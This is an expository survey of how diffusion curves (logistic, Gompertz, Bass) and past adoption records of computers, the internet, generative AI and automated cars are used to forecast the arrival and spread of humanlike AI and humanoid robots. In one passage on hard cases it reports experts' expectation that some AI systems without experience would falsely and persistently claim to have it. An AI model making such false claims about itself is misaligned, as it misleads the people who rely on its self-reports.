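# Forecasting the Arrival of Humanlike Artificial Beings from the Spread of Past Technologies

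## What would count as the arrival of a humanlike artificial being

Diffusion is the spread of an existing technology through the people, households or firms that could use it. Researchers in economics and marketing have traced it for cars, personal computers, the internet and dozens of household appliances. Adoption usually follows an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off. Some forecasters use these records to estimate when humanlike artificial beings, in software or in robot bodies, will exist in large numbers. They reason that if the personal computer took a certain number of years to get from the first machine to half of all homes, a household robot may take about as long. There is no standard method for making such estimates, and the closest studies count different things.

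Forecasters need to settle what the date refers to before they argue about the speed of the adoption curve. One author may use "humanoid robots by 2035" to mean a prototype that walks across a stage, while another means a machine in every second home, and both can be right.

### Humanlike in mind, in body, or in both

Humanlike AI is software that converses, reasons through unfamiliar problems and carries out varied tasks much as a person does, with or without a body. "Much as a person does" is open to dispute, and a lenient reader could argue that such software already exists. The term overlaps with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though AGI need not work in a humanlike way. Forecasters define AGI differently. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 experts, used the term for a system that equals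 or beats people at almost all economically valuable tasks.

A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with a roughly human body. The requirements are mostly physical. It must balance, move through rooms designed for people, grip reliably, and have enough judgement to switch between jobs without being rebuilt, but it need not talk. Some writers prefer the term "android" and require more. *Androids in Human Populations* (IPS, 2022), by Joseph Chamie, a former director of the United Nations Population Division, describes humanoid robots with humanlike appearance and behaviour, and lists speech, sight, hearing, mobility and artificial intelligence among the requirements.

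An artificial human would be humanlike in both mind and body, and remains hypothetical. Its date cannot come before the later of the other two. A forecaster who gives humanlike AI and capable humanoid robots an even chance each by some year can give the combination at most an even chance by that year, and only one in four if the two are independent. (They probably are not, since better software also makes better robots.)

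A "digital mind" is a software system, with or without a body, that is a candidate for moral consideration, meaning that its interests might matter morally. Researchers disagree on what makes a system a candidate.

### Five events that people call arrival

Arrival in the strict sense is the first working example that meets a stated definition, usually marked by a first demonstration. The second event is a product going on sale. The third comes when the adoption share, the fraction of possible users who use the technology at a given time, passes one half. The fourth comes when that share levels off at its ceiling, which may be well below 100%. The fifth, parity, comes when working humanoid robots equal living humans in number. Parity is measured by the installed stock, the number of working units in use, rather than by the adoption share. A household that buys a third robot adds to the stock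 but not to the adoption share.

Many years can separate a finished invention from noticeable sales. Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, measured this gap, which they called incubation, for 32 consumer durables. They dated each invention by the last patent filed before launch, and each launch by the first year with substantial sales data. By these measures, the personal computer was invented in 1962 and launched in 1975, a gap of 13 years. The average gap was 8.3 years, with the electric knife at zero and the dishwasher at 23. All 32 products succeeded in the American market, so the average excludes inventions that never sold.

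Other authors choose different starting dates for the personal computer. Bayus, Kang and Agarwal (2007), in *Creating Growth in New Markets*, date the first commercial machines, the Mark-8 and the MCM-70, to 1974 and the sales takeoff to 1982, when sales rose 291 percent to more than 3 million units. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which compares the uptake of AI with that of older technologies, counts from 1977. The end point is more certain. Newburger (2001), in *Home Computers and Internet Use in the United States*, reports from Census Bureau surveys that 8.2 percent of American households had a computer in 1984, 42.1 percent in December 1998 and 51.0 percent in August 2000.

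| Start of the clock | Year | Years until half of US households had a computer (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Invention, by last patent before launch (Kohli and colleagues) | 1962 | 38 |
| First commercial product (Bayus and colleagues) | 1974 | 26 |
| Launch, by first substantial sales data (Kohli and colleagues) | 1975 | 25 |
| "First PCs" (*AI and the Two Margins of Work*) | 1977 | 23 |
| Sales takeoff (Bayus and colleagues) | 1982 | 18 |

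One technology in one country therefore took anywhere from 18 to 38 years to reach half of homes, depending on which event starts the count. Neither Kohli and colleagues nor Bayus and colleagues record a first demonstration, so the 1962 patent is only a stand-in for it. A forecaster who counts the 38 years from the first sale of a household humanoid would put the date 12 or 13 years too late through that error alone.

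"Half of possible users" also depends on who counts as a possible user. In 1984, when 8.2 percent of households had a computer, 25 percent of employed adults used one at work, according to *AI and the Two Margins of Work*. The share at work was 46 percent in 1993 and 56 percent in 2003, so it passed half between those years. For humanoid robots, the choice between measuring use in homes, factories or care institutions will matter at least as much.

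The levelling off came later and is harder to date. The US Census Bureau's *Computer & Internet Trends in America* (2014) puts the share of households with a computer at 78.9 percent in 2012. The Bureau's *Computer and Internet Use in the United States* gives 79 percent for 2015 from the same survey, which suggests that ownership had levelled off. It also gives 89 percent for 2016, but that figure comes from a different survey, which may explain more of the ten-point rise than new purchases do.

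Very few complicated machines have come close to parity with the human population. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, cite nearly 1.7 billion motor vehicles in use worldwide in 2023, excluding motorcycles. That is about one for every five people, more than a century after the car went on sale. A forecast that most homes in rich countries will have humanoid robots could come true long before the robots reach parity.

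### Three working definitions

Zaccone and colleagues build a population model that counts humanoid robots. Under their first assumption, A1, each robot counts once if it works, is already in use and is "sufficiently general-purpose". This leaves out software agents, industrial robot arms, autonomous vehicles and specialised machines without a human shape. The rule is easy to apply except for the word "sufficiently", for which they offer no test. Because a robot must be in use, a stage demonstration does not qualify, and the earliest event that A1 can date is roughly the first product in use. However, they want to date parity, which they state in assumption A10 is a fact about numbers and implies neither consciousness nor goals of the robots' own.

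They also distinguish parity from two other thresholds. The first is functional and is reached when robots match the output of the human labour force. If each robot did the useful work of four human workers, this would take a quarter as many robots as workers. The second is reached when robots contribute more to the production of new robots than human-run industry does. Either threshold could be reached while humanoids were still a small minority.

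Derek Shiller, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, goes by behaviour. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, lists five traits that an observer can check without settling what consciousness is:

- goals or desires that stay consistent over time and across contexts
- a stable personality with quirks of its own
- the ability to find its way around an environment, digital or physical, and deal with what is in it
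- the ability to learn and to change in beliefs or interests
- general intelligence, creativity or mental flexibility

A system needs several of these traits to count, though not all. Shiller rates each of the five traits 1, 2 or 3 (low, moderate, high), adds the ratings to get *n*, and computes a "mindedness" score of *n*²/225. He squares the sum because he thinks the traits reinforce one another, so a system with a sum of 10 scores about twice as high as one with a sum of 7. A robot friend with top ratings throughout scores 1. A virtual friend, which exists only on a screen or in a voice, scores 0.87, and a virtual assistant scores 0.54. He gives a robot labourer 0.22, but the ratings he lists for it add up to 8, which would make the score 0.28. The lowest possible score is 0.11, and the scale has no cut-off between minds and other software.

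Shiller starts his curves at the first viable product and then follows adoption, so his definition suits the second, third and fourth events. It also requires deciding what counts as one individual. A single model on one cluster of chips might converse as a hundred different virtual friends. Shiller counts these as a hundred individuals because he counts the beings that users encounter. Someone who counted models would count only one, and could postpone any software version of parity almost indefinitely.

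Caviola and Saad define a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. The definition includes brain simulations as well as AI. They told respondents to consider only systems whose capacity to fare well or badly is at least roughly that of a typical human. They set no rule for telling one digital mind from another, partly because they could not find a suitable one. Their question about timing did not need such a rule because it concerned only the creation of the first digital mind.

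Caviola and Saad's use of "arrival", which depends on experience, is the strictest of the three and leaves the least to observe. The first such system could exist in a laboratory, during training, without any product or demonstration. Because there is no agreed test for experience, the event could pass unnoticed, and even good sales data could not date it. The median respondent in early 2025 put a 4.5 percent chance on its happening by the end of that year. One suspicion in the comments Caviola and Saad collected is that people add a new requirement for consciousness each time AI achieves something.

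### Hard cases

Zaccone and colleagues would not count a chatbot that people regularly mistake for a person, because it has no body. The mistake alone would also do little to determine the chatbot's score on Shiller's scale. Top marks for intelligence and the lowest for everything else give a sum of 7 and a score of 0.22, and Shiller writes that a system with clever answers but no stable goals, perception or personality would not qualify strongly. If the same chatbot also had a lasting memory, a steady character and persistent aims, its score would move towards the 0.87 of a virtual friend. Shiller names the companion services Character.AI and Replika as forerunners, but judged in late 2025 that most such products still lost the continuity of a relationship or broke character. On Caviola and Saad's definition, what users believe does not affect whether the chatbot counts. Asking the chatbot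 would not help much either, because their respondents expected some systems without experience to claim falsely and persistently that they have it.

A humanoid that a human operator steers from another room gives nearly the opposite result. A1 doesn't specify who must be in control. If the machine is deployed, works, and can do many jobs under its operator's guidance, it appears to count, and a fleet of such machines could in principle reach parity even if no humanlike software existed. Shiller's traits are harder to apply, because he says that the appearance of goals is what matters, and a remotely steered robot can appear to have goals. But he is counting computer systems, and the robot can be excluded because the goals and personality belong to the operator. The experience also belongs to the operator, which rules the robot out for Caviola and Saad. Public demonstrations of humanoids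 are therefore weak evidence about arrival dates unless the maker discloses how much of the performance was autonomous.

Industrial robot arms have long outperformed workers at particular tasks, and they have spread widely. IPS gives 932 robots per 10,000 employees for South Korea and 605 for Singapore. A1 explicitly excludes the arms. Shiller regards basic industrial robots as closer to sophisticated tools than to minds, and skill at welding is not evidence of subjective experience. None of the three definitions would count the arms as an arrival, and their spread doesn't give a date for humanoids without further argument. The arms still matter economically, and a forecaster who cares more about jobs than about humanlike beings might do better to count them and ignore the definitions.

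The last case is a lifelike figure with little intelligence. Appearance does not count on Shiller's scale, though he would include an unintelligent system that had a coherent personality and learned from its interactions with the world. A humanlike face is not evidence of experience either. Chamie's examples of androids in IPS include Nadine, a receptionist at a university in Singapore, and Erica, a newsreader on Japanese television. He also mentions Sophia, to which Saudi Arabia granted citizenship. Nadine's and Erica's jobs are far from general purpose, so a strict reading of A1 would exclude them.

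Zaccone and colleagues start their model from about 10,000 humanoids in 2025, an order-of-magnitude estimate from a later essay by Chamie. If Chamie's count still includes humanoid receptionists and newsreaders, then fewer than 10,000 machines met the general-purpose condition that year, and the model's curve should start lower.

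## How a diffusion curve produces a date

To turn a starting count, such as Zaccone and colleagues' 10,000 humanoids, into a forecast, a forecaster needs a rule for how the stock grows. The rule is usually a differential equation that relates the number of new units per year to the number already in use. The forecaster solves the equation to get a curve, chooses a level, such as one million robots or half of all homes, and works out when the curve reaches it. The standard curves are the exponential, logistic, Gompertz and Bass. They rest on different assumptions about why growth slows, and the choice between them can move the date by decades.

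### Four rules for growth

Exponential growth means that the stock grows by the same proportion every year, however large it already is. If N is the stock, t the number of years since the start and r the growth rate, then the increase per year is

dN/dt = rN

and the solution is

N(t) = N₀ exp(rt)

Here N₀ is the starting stock, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The stock doubles every (ln 2)/r years, or every 1.4 years at r = 0.5. Solving for t gives the number of years until the stock reaches a target, t = ln(target/N₀)/r. At r = 0.5, a stock of 10,000 units reaches one million in 9.2 years.

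The same formula gives the effect of an error on the forecast date. If only half of the 10,000 machines of 2025 are general-purpose enough to count, every later date slips by one doubling time, or 1.4 years. If the growth rate is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the wait for a million units rises to 11.5 years, and the delay grows with the target. A rough count of today's robots therefore distorts the forecast less than a rough growth rate does. The larger problem with the exponential is that its growth never slows, which no product can sustain.

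The logistic curve adds a ceiling, K. Its usual justification is imitation: people buy because they see others who own the product, and as the stock nears K, fewer people remain who could still copy them. The increase per year becomes

dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)

with the solution

N(t) = K/(1 + A exp(−rt)), where A = (K − N₀)/N₀

While N is much smaller than K, the bracket in the growth equation is almost 1 and the curve is nearly exponential. The yearly increase is largest when N reaches half of K, and the slowdown afterwards mirrors the earlier acceleration. A logistic curve also needs some units in place at the start, because without owners to imitate, nobody adopts the technology and N stays at zero.

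The Gompertz curve has a ceiling too, but the slowdown begins at once. The proportional growth rate starts at some value r₀ and shrinks at a constant rate c, whether or not the market is anywhere near full:

dN/dt = r₀ exp(−ct) N

Solving this gives

N(t) = K exp(−b exp(−ct)), where b = r₀/c = ln(K/N₀)

The yearly increase on a Gompertz curve peaks when the total reaches K/e, about 37 percent of the ceiling, and a long tail follows. The difference from the logistic curve looks modest on a graph but can shift a forecast by decades. With 10,000 units at the start, an initial growth rate of 0.5 and a ceiling of one billion, the logistic curve reaches half the ceiling after 23 years and the Gompertz curve after 65. Most of that gap arises because the starting number is so far below the ceiling. If both curves began at a tenth of the ceiling, they would reach the halfway point only about one year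 apart. The choice of curve therefore matters most for forecasts that start from a handful of humanoid robots.

Frank Bass published the fourth curve in 1969, for consumer durables. El Zarwi, Vij and Walker (2017), in *A Discrete Choice Framework for Modeling and Forecasting The Adoption and Diffusion*, describe his division of buyers into innovators, who decide independently of everyone else, and imitators, who feel the pressure of those who have already bought. Let F be the share of eventual buyers who have bought so far. Someone who has not yet bought does so at a rate of p + qF per year, and the share still to buy is 1 − F. Multiplying the two gives the equation in the form that Maier and Scherer (2026), in *Predicting future insurance markets*, use for electric cars in Germany:

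dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F), with F = 0 at t = 0

F(t) = [1 − exp(−(p + q)t)] / [1 + (q/p) exp(−(p + q)t)]

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the yearly rate at which people buy regardless of what others do, for instance because of advertising or their own curiosity. The coefficient of imitation, q, measures how much that rate rises as ownership spreads. Despite its name, q also includes the effect of practical gains from a larger user base, such as more apps for a phone. The third parameter, m, is the market size, or the number of people who will ever buy. Multiplying F by m converts the share into a number of buyers.

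The Bass equation reduces to the logistic when p is zero. If q is zero instead, there is no S-curve, and sales are highest on the first day. The p term also lets growth begin from nothing, so the Bass curve, unlike the logistic, can start at the first sale. The curve counts only first purchases, so anyone who wants to date parity has to account for second robots, replacements and scrapped machines separately.

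### A worked example

Take p = 0.03 and q = 0.38, purely as an illustration. In the first year 3.6 percent of eventual buyers buy. Sales then climb as imitation sets in, and fall once the remaining buyers become scarce. They peak when (p + qF)(1 − F) is at its largest, which happens at F = ½(1 − p/q), or 46 percent of eventual buyers. Setting the solution equal to that share gives the time of the peak:

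t = ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 2.54/0.41 = 6.2 years

At the peak, 11 percent of eventual buyers buy within a year. Half have bought after 6.6 years, and nine tenths after 11.8.

These dates do not depend on the market size, m. Two products with the same p and q peak the same number of years after launch, whether they have a million eventual buyers or a billion. But the time a product takes to reach a fixed number of units depends heavily on m. With a billion eventual buyers, the curve reaches 100 million units after 2.3 years. With 200 million, it takes 6.6 years, and with 90 million it never reaches that number.

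All these times are measured from launch. Sales peak in 2033 if the product goes on sale in 2027, and in 2046 if it goes on sale in 2040. The forecaster has to get the launch year from another source, because p, q and m describe only what happens after launch, at t = 0.

Kohli and colleagues found that durables with a longer gap between development and launch tended to have a lower p and a later sales peak. The gap therefore helps predict the shape of the curve after launch, and they report that using it improved forecasts early in a product's life. But measuring the gap requires knowing the launch date.

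Even after launch, sales may not follow the smooth early part of the curve. *The challenges of pre-launch forecasting of adoption time series for new durable products* (Goodwin, Meeran and Dyussekeneva, 2014) reviews studies in which really new consumer durables took ten years on average before sales took off. Bass advised against applying his model until adoptions had reached 1 to 3 percent of their peak level. A forecaster who starts a textbook Bass curve at the first sale of a household humanoid could therefore be a decade early, even with the correct p and q.

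### Why early sales do not reveal the ceiling

A few years of sales data are enough to estimate a curve's growth rate fairly well, but not its ceiling, as two logistic curves show. Both start at 10,000 units and grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of one billion units and the other ten billion. An exponential curve is included for comparison.

| Years after start | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 10 billion | Logistic, ceiling 1 billion |
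|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.484 million | 1.484 million | 1.482 million |
| 20 | 220 million | 216 million | 181 million |
| 30 | 32.7 billion | 7.7 billion | 0.97 billion |

After ten years the two logistic curves differ by about 0.1 percent. Nobody counts robots in use that precisely, so even ten years of perfectly logistic growth would barely help a forecaster choose between the two ceilings. But the choice greatly changes the forecast, because the stock passes one billion after 23 years under the higher ceiling and never does under the lower one.

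Rooftop solar panels in Catalonia are a small-scale example. *An Analytics Framework for Modeling Residential Photovoltaic Adoption and Decision Dynamics* (Callau-Boix, Toral and Colet, 2026) uses a register of installations that runs to May 2024. The number of home installations grew roughly exponentially from June 2016 until 2022, and an exponential curve fitted to the figures up to June 2023 doubles about every nine months. Growth slowed in 2023. A logistic curve fitted to the data through May 2024 puts the fastest growth at the end of January 2023 and the ceiling at 118,600 installations. Fitting the Bass model gave a p of zero, so the simpler logistic did just as well. Callau-Boix and colleagues note that good estimates need data from after the growth peak. On a logistic curve, that peak comes when half of all eventual adopters have already adopted, so most of the dates worth forecasting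 have passed by then.

Forecasters can also conclude that a market has reached its ceiling when it has not. A study with data up to 2006 used an extended Bass model and judged that some early solar markets, including Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, had reached maturity. Bunea, Della Posta and colleagues (2019) report in *What do adoption patterns of solar panels observed so far tell about governments' incentive?* that more than 95 percent of the world's solar capacity at the time they wrote dated from after 2007, and that installations grew dramatically in every country they examined. They see this as a sign of how complex the solar market is and do not call it a failure of the Bass model, but that distinction would have been little help to someone who wanted a date in 2006.

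Bunea and colleagues later had ten more years of data but met the same difficulty. They could estimate the market size from the installations themselves in only a few of their 26 countries. For the rest, they had to set it using other information, and in the main analysis they used the nearest national target for solar power. This is reasonable, but it means the ceiling of the curve in those countries is a government policy target.

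### Borrowing the parameters

Before launch there are no sales, so every parameter has to come from elsewhere. Maier and Scherer distinguish three approaches. Managers can judge what the curve will look like. Forecasters can take p and q from a similar product already on sale. Or they can use Bayesian methods, which start with a probability distribution over p, q and m, often based on earlier products, and revise it as sales come in. Bayesian methods show uncertainty most clearly, but before the first sale they add no information beyond what came from earlier products and experts.

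In a well-known case of borrowing, Bass and his co-workers forecast satellite television subscriptions in the United States from 1994 to 1999. They asked managers whether subscriptions would grow more like sales of colour television in the 1960s or like cable subscriptions in the 1980s. The managers chose cable, so the forecast used cable's p and q. Forecasters normally estimate the market size from surveys of buying intentions, population data or further judgement, because the size of a market in one decade is a poor guide to the size of a different market in another.

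Goodwin, Dyussekeneva and Meeran (2013) ran the most thorough test of how far wrong this goes in *The use of analogies in forecasting the annual sales of new electronics products*. They used sales up to 1995 to estimate p and q for 23 electronics products that came on sale in the United States before that year, from black-and-white television to the fax machine. They then used those values to forecast yearly sales of 21 later products, including digital cameras, DVD players and smartphones, and compared the forecasts with 210 actual yearly figures. They expressed each error as a percentage of the product's average yearly sales.

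| Where p and q came from | Average error |
|---|---|
| The new product's own sales, with hindsight | 13.7% |
| The best single earlier product, chosen with hindsight | 30.1% |
| Average of all 23 earlier products | 53.3% |
| The single most similar earlier product | 64.9% |
| One earlier product at random | 69.3% |
| Published averages for consumer electronics, two sets | 69.0% and 103.1% |

The top row shows that the Bass curve describes these products fairly well, but forecasters have no way to know the right p and q in advance. Smartphones are the clearest example. A Bass curve fitted with hindsight matches their sales to within 2.1 percent, while a forecast based on the average of all 23 earlier products missed by 59.5 percent.

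Choosing a past product for its similarity to the new one did not improve forecasts much either. Goodwin and colleagues compared products on 13 features, such as portability, usefulness to a small business and the number of days an average earner had to work to buy one. The most similar product did not forecast significantly better than one drawn at random. Averaging several products helped more than choosing carefully among them, and most of the gain came from the first five or six. This suggests that a forecast for humanoid robots would gain more from averaging several past products than from deciding whether a robot is more like a car or a dishwasher.

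All these figures make the method look better than it would be in practice, because Goodwin and colleagues took each product's market size from its later sales. A forecaster would have had to guess it.

Part of the error was systematic. The later products had a higher q than the earlier ones, perhaps because the internet strengthened word of mouth or because prices fell faster. Goodwin and colleagues also tried predicting q from product features by regression, but their predictions were too low by 0.26 on average. They measured errors in sales, not years, but the peak formula shows roughly how such a mistake affects a date. In the worked example above, a true q of 0.64 instead of 0.38 brings the peak forward from 6.2 years to 4.6. With p at 0.002, the same difference in q brings the peak forward by nearly five years, from 13.7 to 9.0.

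Estimates of q based on recent products tend to be too high because the sales records are short. Old products have long records but come from markets that no longer exist. In their 2014 review, Goodwin and colleagues add that for radical innovations, the chance of finding an earlier product with a similar pattern may be so low that forecasting by analogy is inadvisable. A general-purpose robot with a human body could reasonably be considered a radical innovation.

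### Automated cars as a test case

Researchers have still made forecasts with borrowed parameters, and those for automated cars are the closest published parallel to humanoid robots. *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (Duboz, Raileanu and colleagues, 2025) forecasts the share of new cars in the European Union and the United Kingdom at each level of automation up to 2050. The engineering body SAE International defines the levels, which run from 0 to 5. Level 3 is conditional automation, Level 4 is high automation and Level 5 is full automation.

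Duboz and colleagues used 0.002 for p throughout, a value they took from studies of how new car technology spread in Europe. They had no such source for q, so they adjusted it until the curves matched other people's forecasts, for instance that 39 percent of new cars would have Level 2 in 2025 and 8 percent would have Level 3 in 2030. They gave Levels 4 and 5 the same q as Level 3, at first 0.3, and took the market size from official projections of new car registrations. Only p is therefore based on how past technologies spread, while the steepness of the curves reproduces what consultancies and other forecasters already expected.

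Duboz and colleagues then interviewed seven experts for 25 to 40 minutes each. Several thought that Level 2 cars would stay on the market longer than the draft assumed, so the team enlarged the market for Level 2 and shrank the markets for higher levels. In the baseline scenario, the market size for Level 4 fell from 221 million vehicles to 111 million, and q rose to 0.335. The team had no Level 4 sales figures to use instead of the experts' judgment.

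The launch year is also an assumption. Duboz and colleagues define it as the year in which a level of automation makes up 1 percent of new registrations, so it comes later than the first robotaxi rides, which were already available to paying passengers in some American cities. For Level 4 they assume 2030, 2035 or 2040, depending on the scenario. The predictions behind these years vary widely, and those made before 2019 were more optimistic than later ones. Duboz and colleagues cite a review that found that, as of September 2022, none of the earlier predictions for Levels 3 to 5 had come true.

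With the baseline values, the peak formula gives 15 years from launch, so a Level 4 launch in 2035 puts peak sales at about 2050. The slow scenario has a q of 0.26 and a launch in 2040, which puts the peak between 2058 and 2059. Five of the roughly eight years between these peaks come from the later launch, and the rest come from slower imitation. The value of p matters even more. If p were 0.03, as in the worked example, and q stayed at 0.335, the baseline peak would come within seven years of launch, in about 2042.

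The first draft set the baseline launch of Level 5 cars in 2040. Five of the seven experts doubted that such cars would be available even by 2050, and Duboz and colleagues moved the launch to 2045. Level 5 has no curve in the slow scenario because its assumed launch falls after 2050.

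## How fast earlier technologies spread

Forecasters borrow growth rates from records of technologies that have already spread. As with the personal computer, the recorded speed depends on who counts as a user and when the count starts. A few records instead measure how much of the work the technology does.

### Four technologies on one clock

*AI and the Two Margins of Work* uses American data to compare how fast electricity, the personal computer, the internet and AI spread, measuring time from what it calls the first usable product of each. For electricity this is the power line from Niagara to Buffalo (1896), for computers the first mass-market machines (1977), and for the internet its opening to commercial use (1995). For AI it is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI released in February 2019.

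| Technology | What the figures count | Adoption, with years since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity in factories | Share of factory power from electric motors | 10% (year 8) |
| Electricity at home | Dwellings with electric service | about 40% (year 26) |
| Computers at work | Employed adults | 25% (7), 37% (12), 46% (16), 56% (26) |
| Computers at home | Households | about 40% (year 22) |
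| Internet at work | Employed adults | 16% (2), 26% (5), 42% (6), 42% (8) |
| Internet at home | Households | about 40% (year 5) |
| Generative AI at work | Employed adults | 33% (5), 45% (7) |
| AI in firms | Businesses with employees | 24% (7) |

The rows are not fully comparable, even though they share a time scale. The factory figure measures intensity, so one large electrified plant counts for more than many small workshops. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* notes that the share of firms using AI is close to the share of workers who used a computer seven years after 1977, but firms and workers are different units. Internet use at work rose by 16 points between 2000 and 2001 and then not at all until 2003, which may be due as much to the surveys as to real changes in use.

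The spread of smartphones and industrial robots is harder to time, because the usual figures don't give the share of people or factories that have adopted them. For smartphones, Goodwin and colleagues used yearly sales, which include replacements. Industrial robots are usually counted per 10,000 employees. South Korea's figure of 932 is about one robot for every 11 employees, but it could come from a few factories with many robots or many factories with a few each. The measure can also exceed 100 percent, because a factory can have more robots than workers.

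### Why workers are ahead of their employers

The most regular figures on generative AI come from a quarterly online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, give the share of employed adults who say they use it for their job. The share was 33.3 percent in the third quarter of 2024, fell to 31.0 percent in the next, and then rose every quarter to 45.2 percent in the second quarter of 2026. Their companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* (2026), which also includes private use and people without jobs, rose from 44.6 to 61.8 percent over the same period.

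Workers who say they use AI may use it very little. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports that in November 2025 about 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their job and 35 percent had used it in the previous week, but only 12 percent had used it every day. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) shows the same pattern by occupation. In more than 80 percent of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but at least half use it in only 40 percent of occupations.

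Firms report much lower figures. Every two weeks the US Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", and the share answering yes rose from 3.7 percent in September 2023 to 10 percent in October 2025. The Bureau then widened the question to any business function, and the new series began at 17 percent. Allen found that the new wording more than doubled the reported rate among manufacturers. A forecaster who joined the two series could mistake the change in wording for a jump in adoption.

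The survey's wording changed again on 19 October 2026. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), an executive order led the survey to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. In the first results under the new wording, reported in IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI*, the share answering yes fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent, while the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 percent. Among firms that gave a definite answer, however, the share using AI rose from 27.2 to 28.1 percent, so the fall in yes answers is poor evidence that adoption has peaked.

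Most of the disagreement between surveys comes from what they count, as the results for late 2025 in Allen's note make clear.

| Survey | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December | Firms using AI, each counted once | 18% |
| Bick and colleagues, November | Workers using generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Atlanta Fed survey of executives, November | Workers whose firm uses large language models | 54% |
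| Same survey | Workers whose firm uses any AI | 78% |

Large firms use AI more than small ones. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workforce. They therefore have little effect on a count of firms, even though their employees would give more than half of the answers in a random sample of workers.

By a rough calculation, weighting firms by employment closes roughly half of the gap between the share of firms that use AI and the 45 percent of workers who use generative AI. In Willison's averages to October 2026, AI use runs from about 23 percent in firms with fewer than 50 employees to 40.7 percent in those with 250 or more. Weighting each size group by its share of employment instead of its share of firms raises the overall rate from about 24 to about 34 percent. Distribution Strategy Group's *Census Bureau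 Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026) gives an employment-weighted rate of 32 percent for earlier in the year.

The other half is larger than it looks. Not everyone at a firm that uses AI uses it personally, so the employment-weighted rate should be higher than the rate for workers, as it is in the Atlanta Fed survey. Allen suggests several reasons why the Census figure is too low. Firms may count only substantial use, and about a tenth of respondents don't know the answer. Employees may also use AI without telling anyone, though he doubts that this still matters much, given how many executives report that their firms use it. The executives' figures could be too high, because senior managers are under pressure to look efficient. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. They reported AI use at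 69 percent of their firms, but on average they used it themselves for only 1.5 hours a week.

An employee can try a chatbot on a computer already on the desk, while a firm usually has to change how it works before it gets much out of one. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* finds that firms also lagged behind their workers in adopting electricity and the personal computer. For humanoid robots at work, data on adoption by firms is probably the better guide, since few employees will bring in their own.

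Firms have predicted their near-term use of AI fairly well. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, when 17 to 20 percent of businesses used AI, 20 to 23 percent expected to use it within six months. The actual share in October was slightly higher than that. The Economic Innovation Group, an American research organisation, found that expected use under the old survey question began to climb in August 2024, and that actual use began to rise faster about six months later. Nobody has shown that firms' plans predict adoption ten years ahead, or adoption of a product they have never seen.

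### What a forecaster would have got wrong in 1989

Computer use at work makes a good test of extrapolation because the later figures are known. Suppose that a forecaster in 1989 had the two readings then available, 25 percent of workers in 1984 and 37 percent in 1989, and assumed that everyone would eventually use a computer. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent, the logarithm of the ratio of users to non-users rises by the same amount every year:

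ln(0.25/0.75) = −1.10 in 1984

ln(0.37/0.63) = −0.53 in 1989

The yearly increase, r, is therefore 0.57/5, or about 0.113. Carrying the line forward and converting back to shares gives the forecasts.

| Year | Forecast | Actual | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 48% | 46% | 2 points |
| 2003 | 74% | 56% | 18 points |

The forecast was good four years ahead, and anyone checking it in 1993 would have had reason to trust the method. By 2003 it was badly off. The curve passed 56 percent around the end of 1995, but the survey did not show that level until 2003. The forecast was about seven years early, even though the technology was already on a third of workers' desks when the forecaster made it.

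The forecaster's most likely mistake was assuming a ceiling of 100 percent. Under that assumption, forecast growth peaked in the mid-1990s at nearly 3 percentage points a year. Actual use rose by about 2.4 points a year in the late 1980s, 2.25 in the early 1990s and only 1 point a year over the following decade. Many jobs in 2003 may not have needed a computer. But growth could also have slowed for other reasons, and four readings are too few to distinguish these explanations or to determine whether use was near its final level at 56 percent or had only paused there.

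Waiting until 1993 would have helped. With three readings, the forecaster could have estimated the ceiling from the data, getting 66 percent and a forecast of 60 percent for 2003. The apparent success of that forecast depends on the survey being accurate to a fraction of a percentage point. A 1993 reading of 47 percent instead of 46 would have raised the ceiling to 78 percent and the forecast to 66, while a reading of 45 would have lowered them to 58 and 55. Ordinary sampling error could have produced any of these three readings.

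Forecasters could make the same mistake with generative AI today. Two logistic curves through the first and latest readings from Bick and colleagues, one with a ceiling of 100 percent and one with a ceiling of 60 percent, both pass half of all workers within a year of the latest reading. By the middle of 2030, the first reaches 72 percent and the second 58 percent. These curves are only illustrations, but they suggest that the data can be used to forecast when adoption will reach half of workers, but not when it will reach three quarters. Half is close enough to today's level that the ceiling hardly matters.

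### How long technologies take to reach other countries

All the figures so far are for the United States, which adopts most technologies early. The best-known estimates for the rest of the world come from *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010), which used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. It found that, on average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, though the lag varied widely between technologies and between countries.

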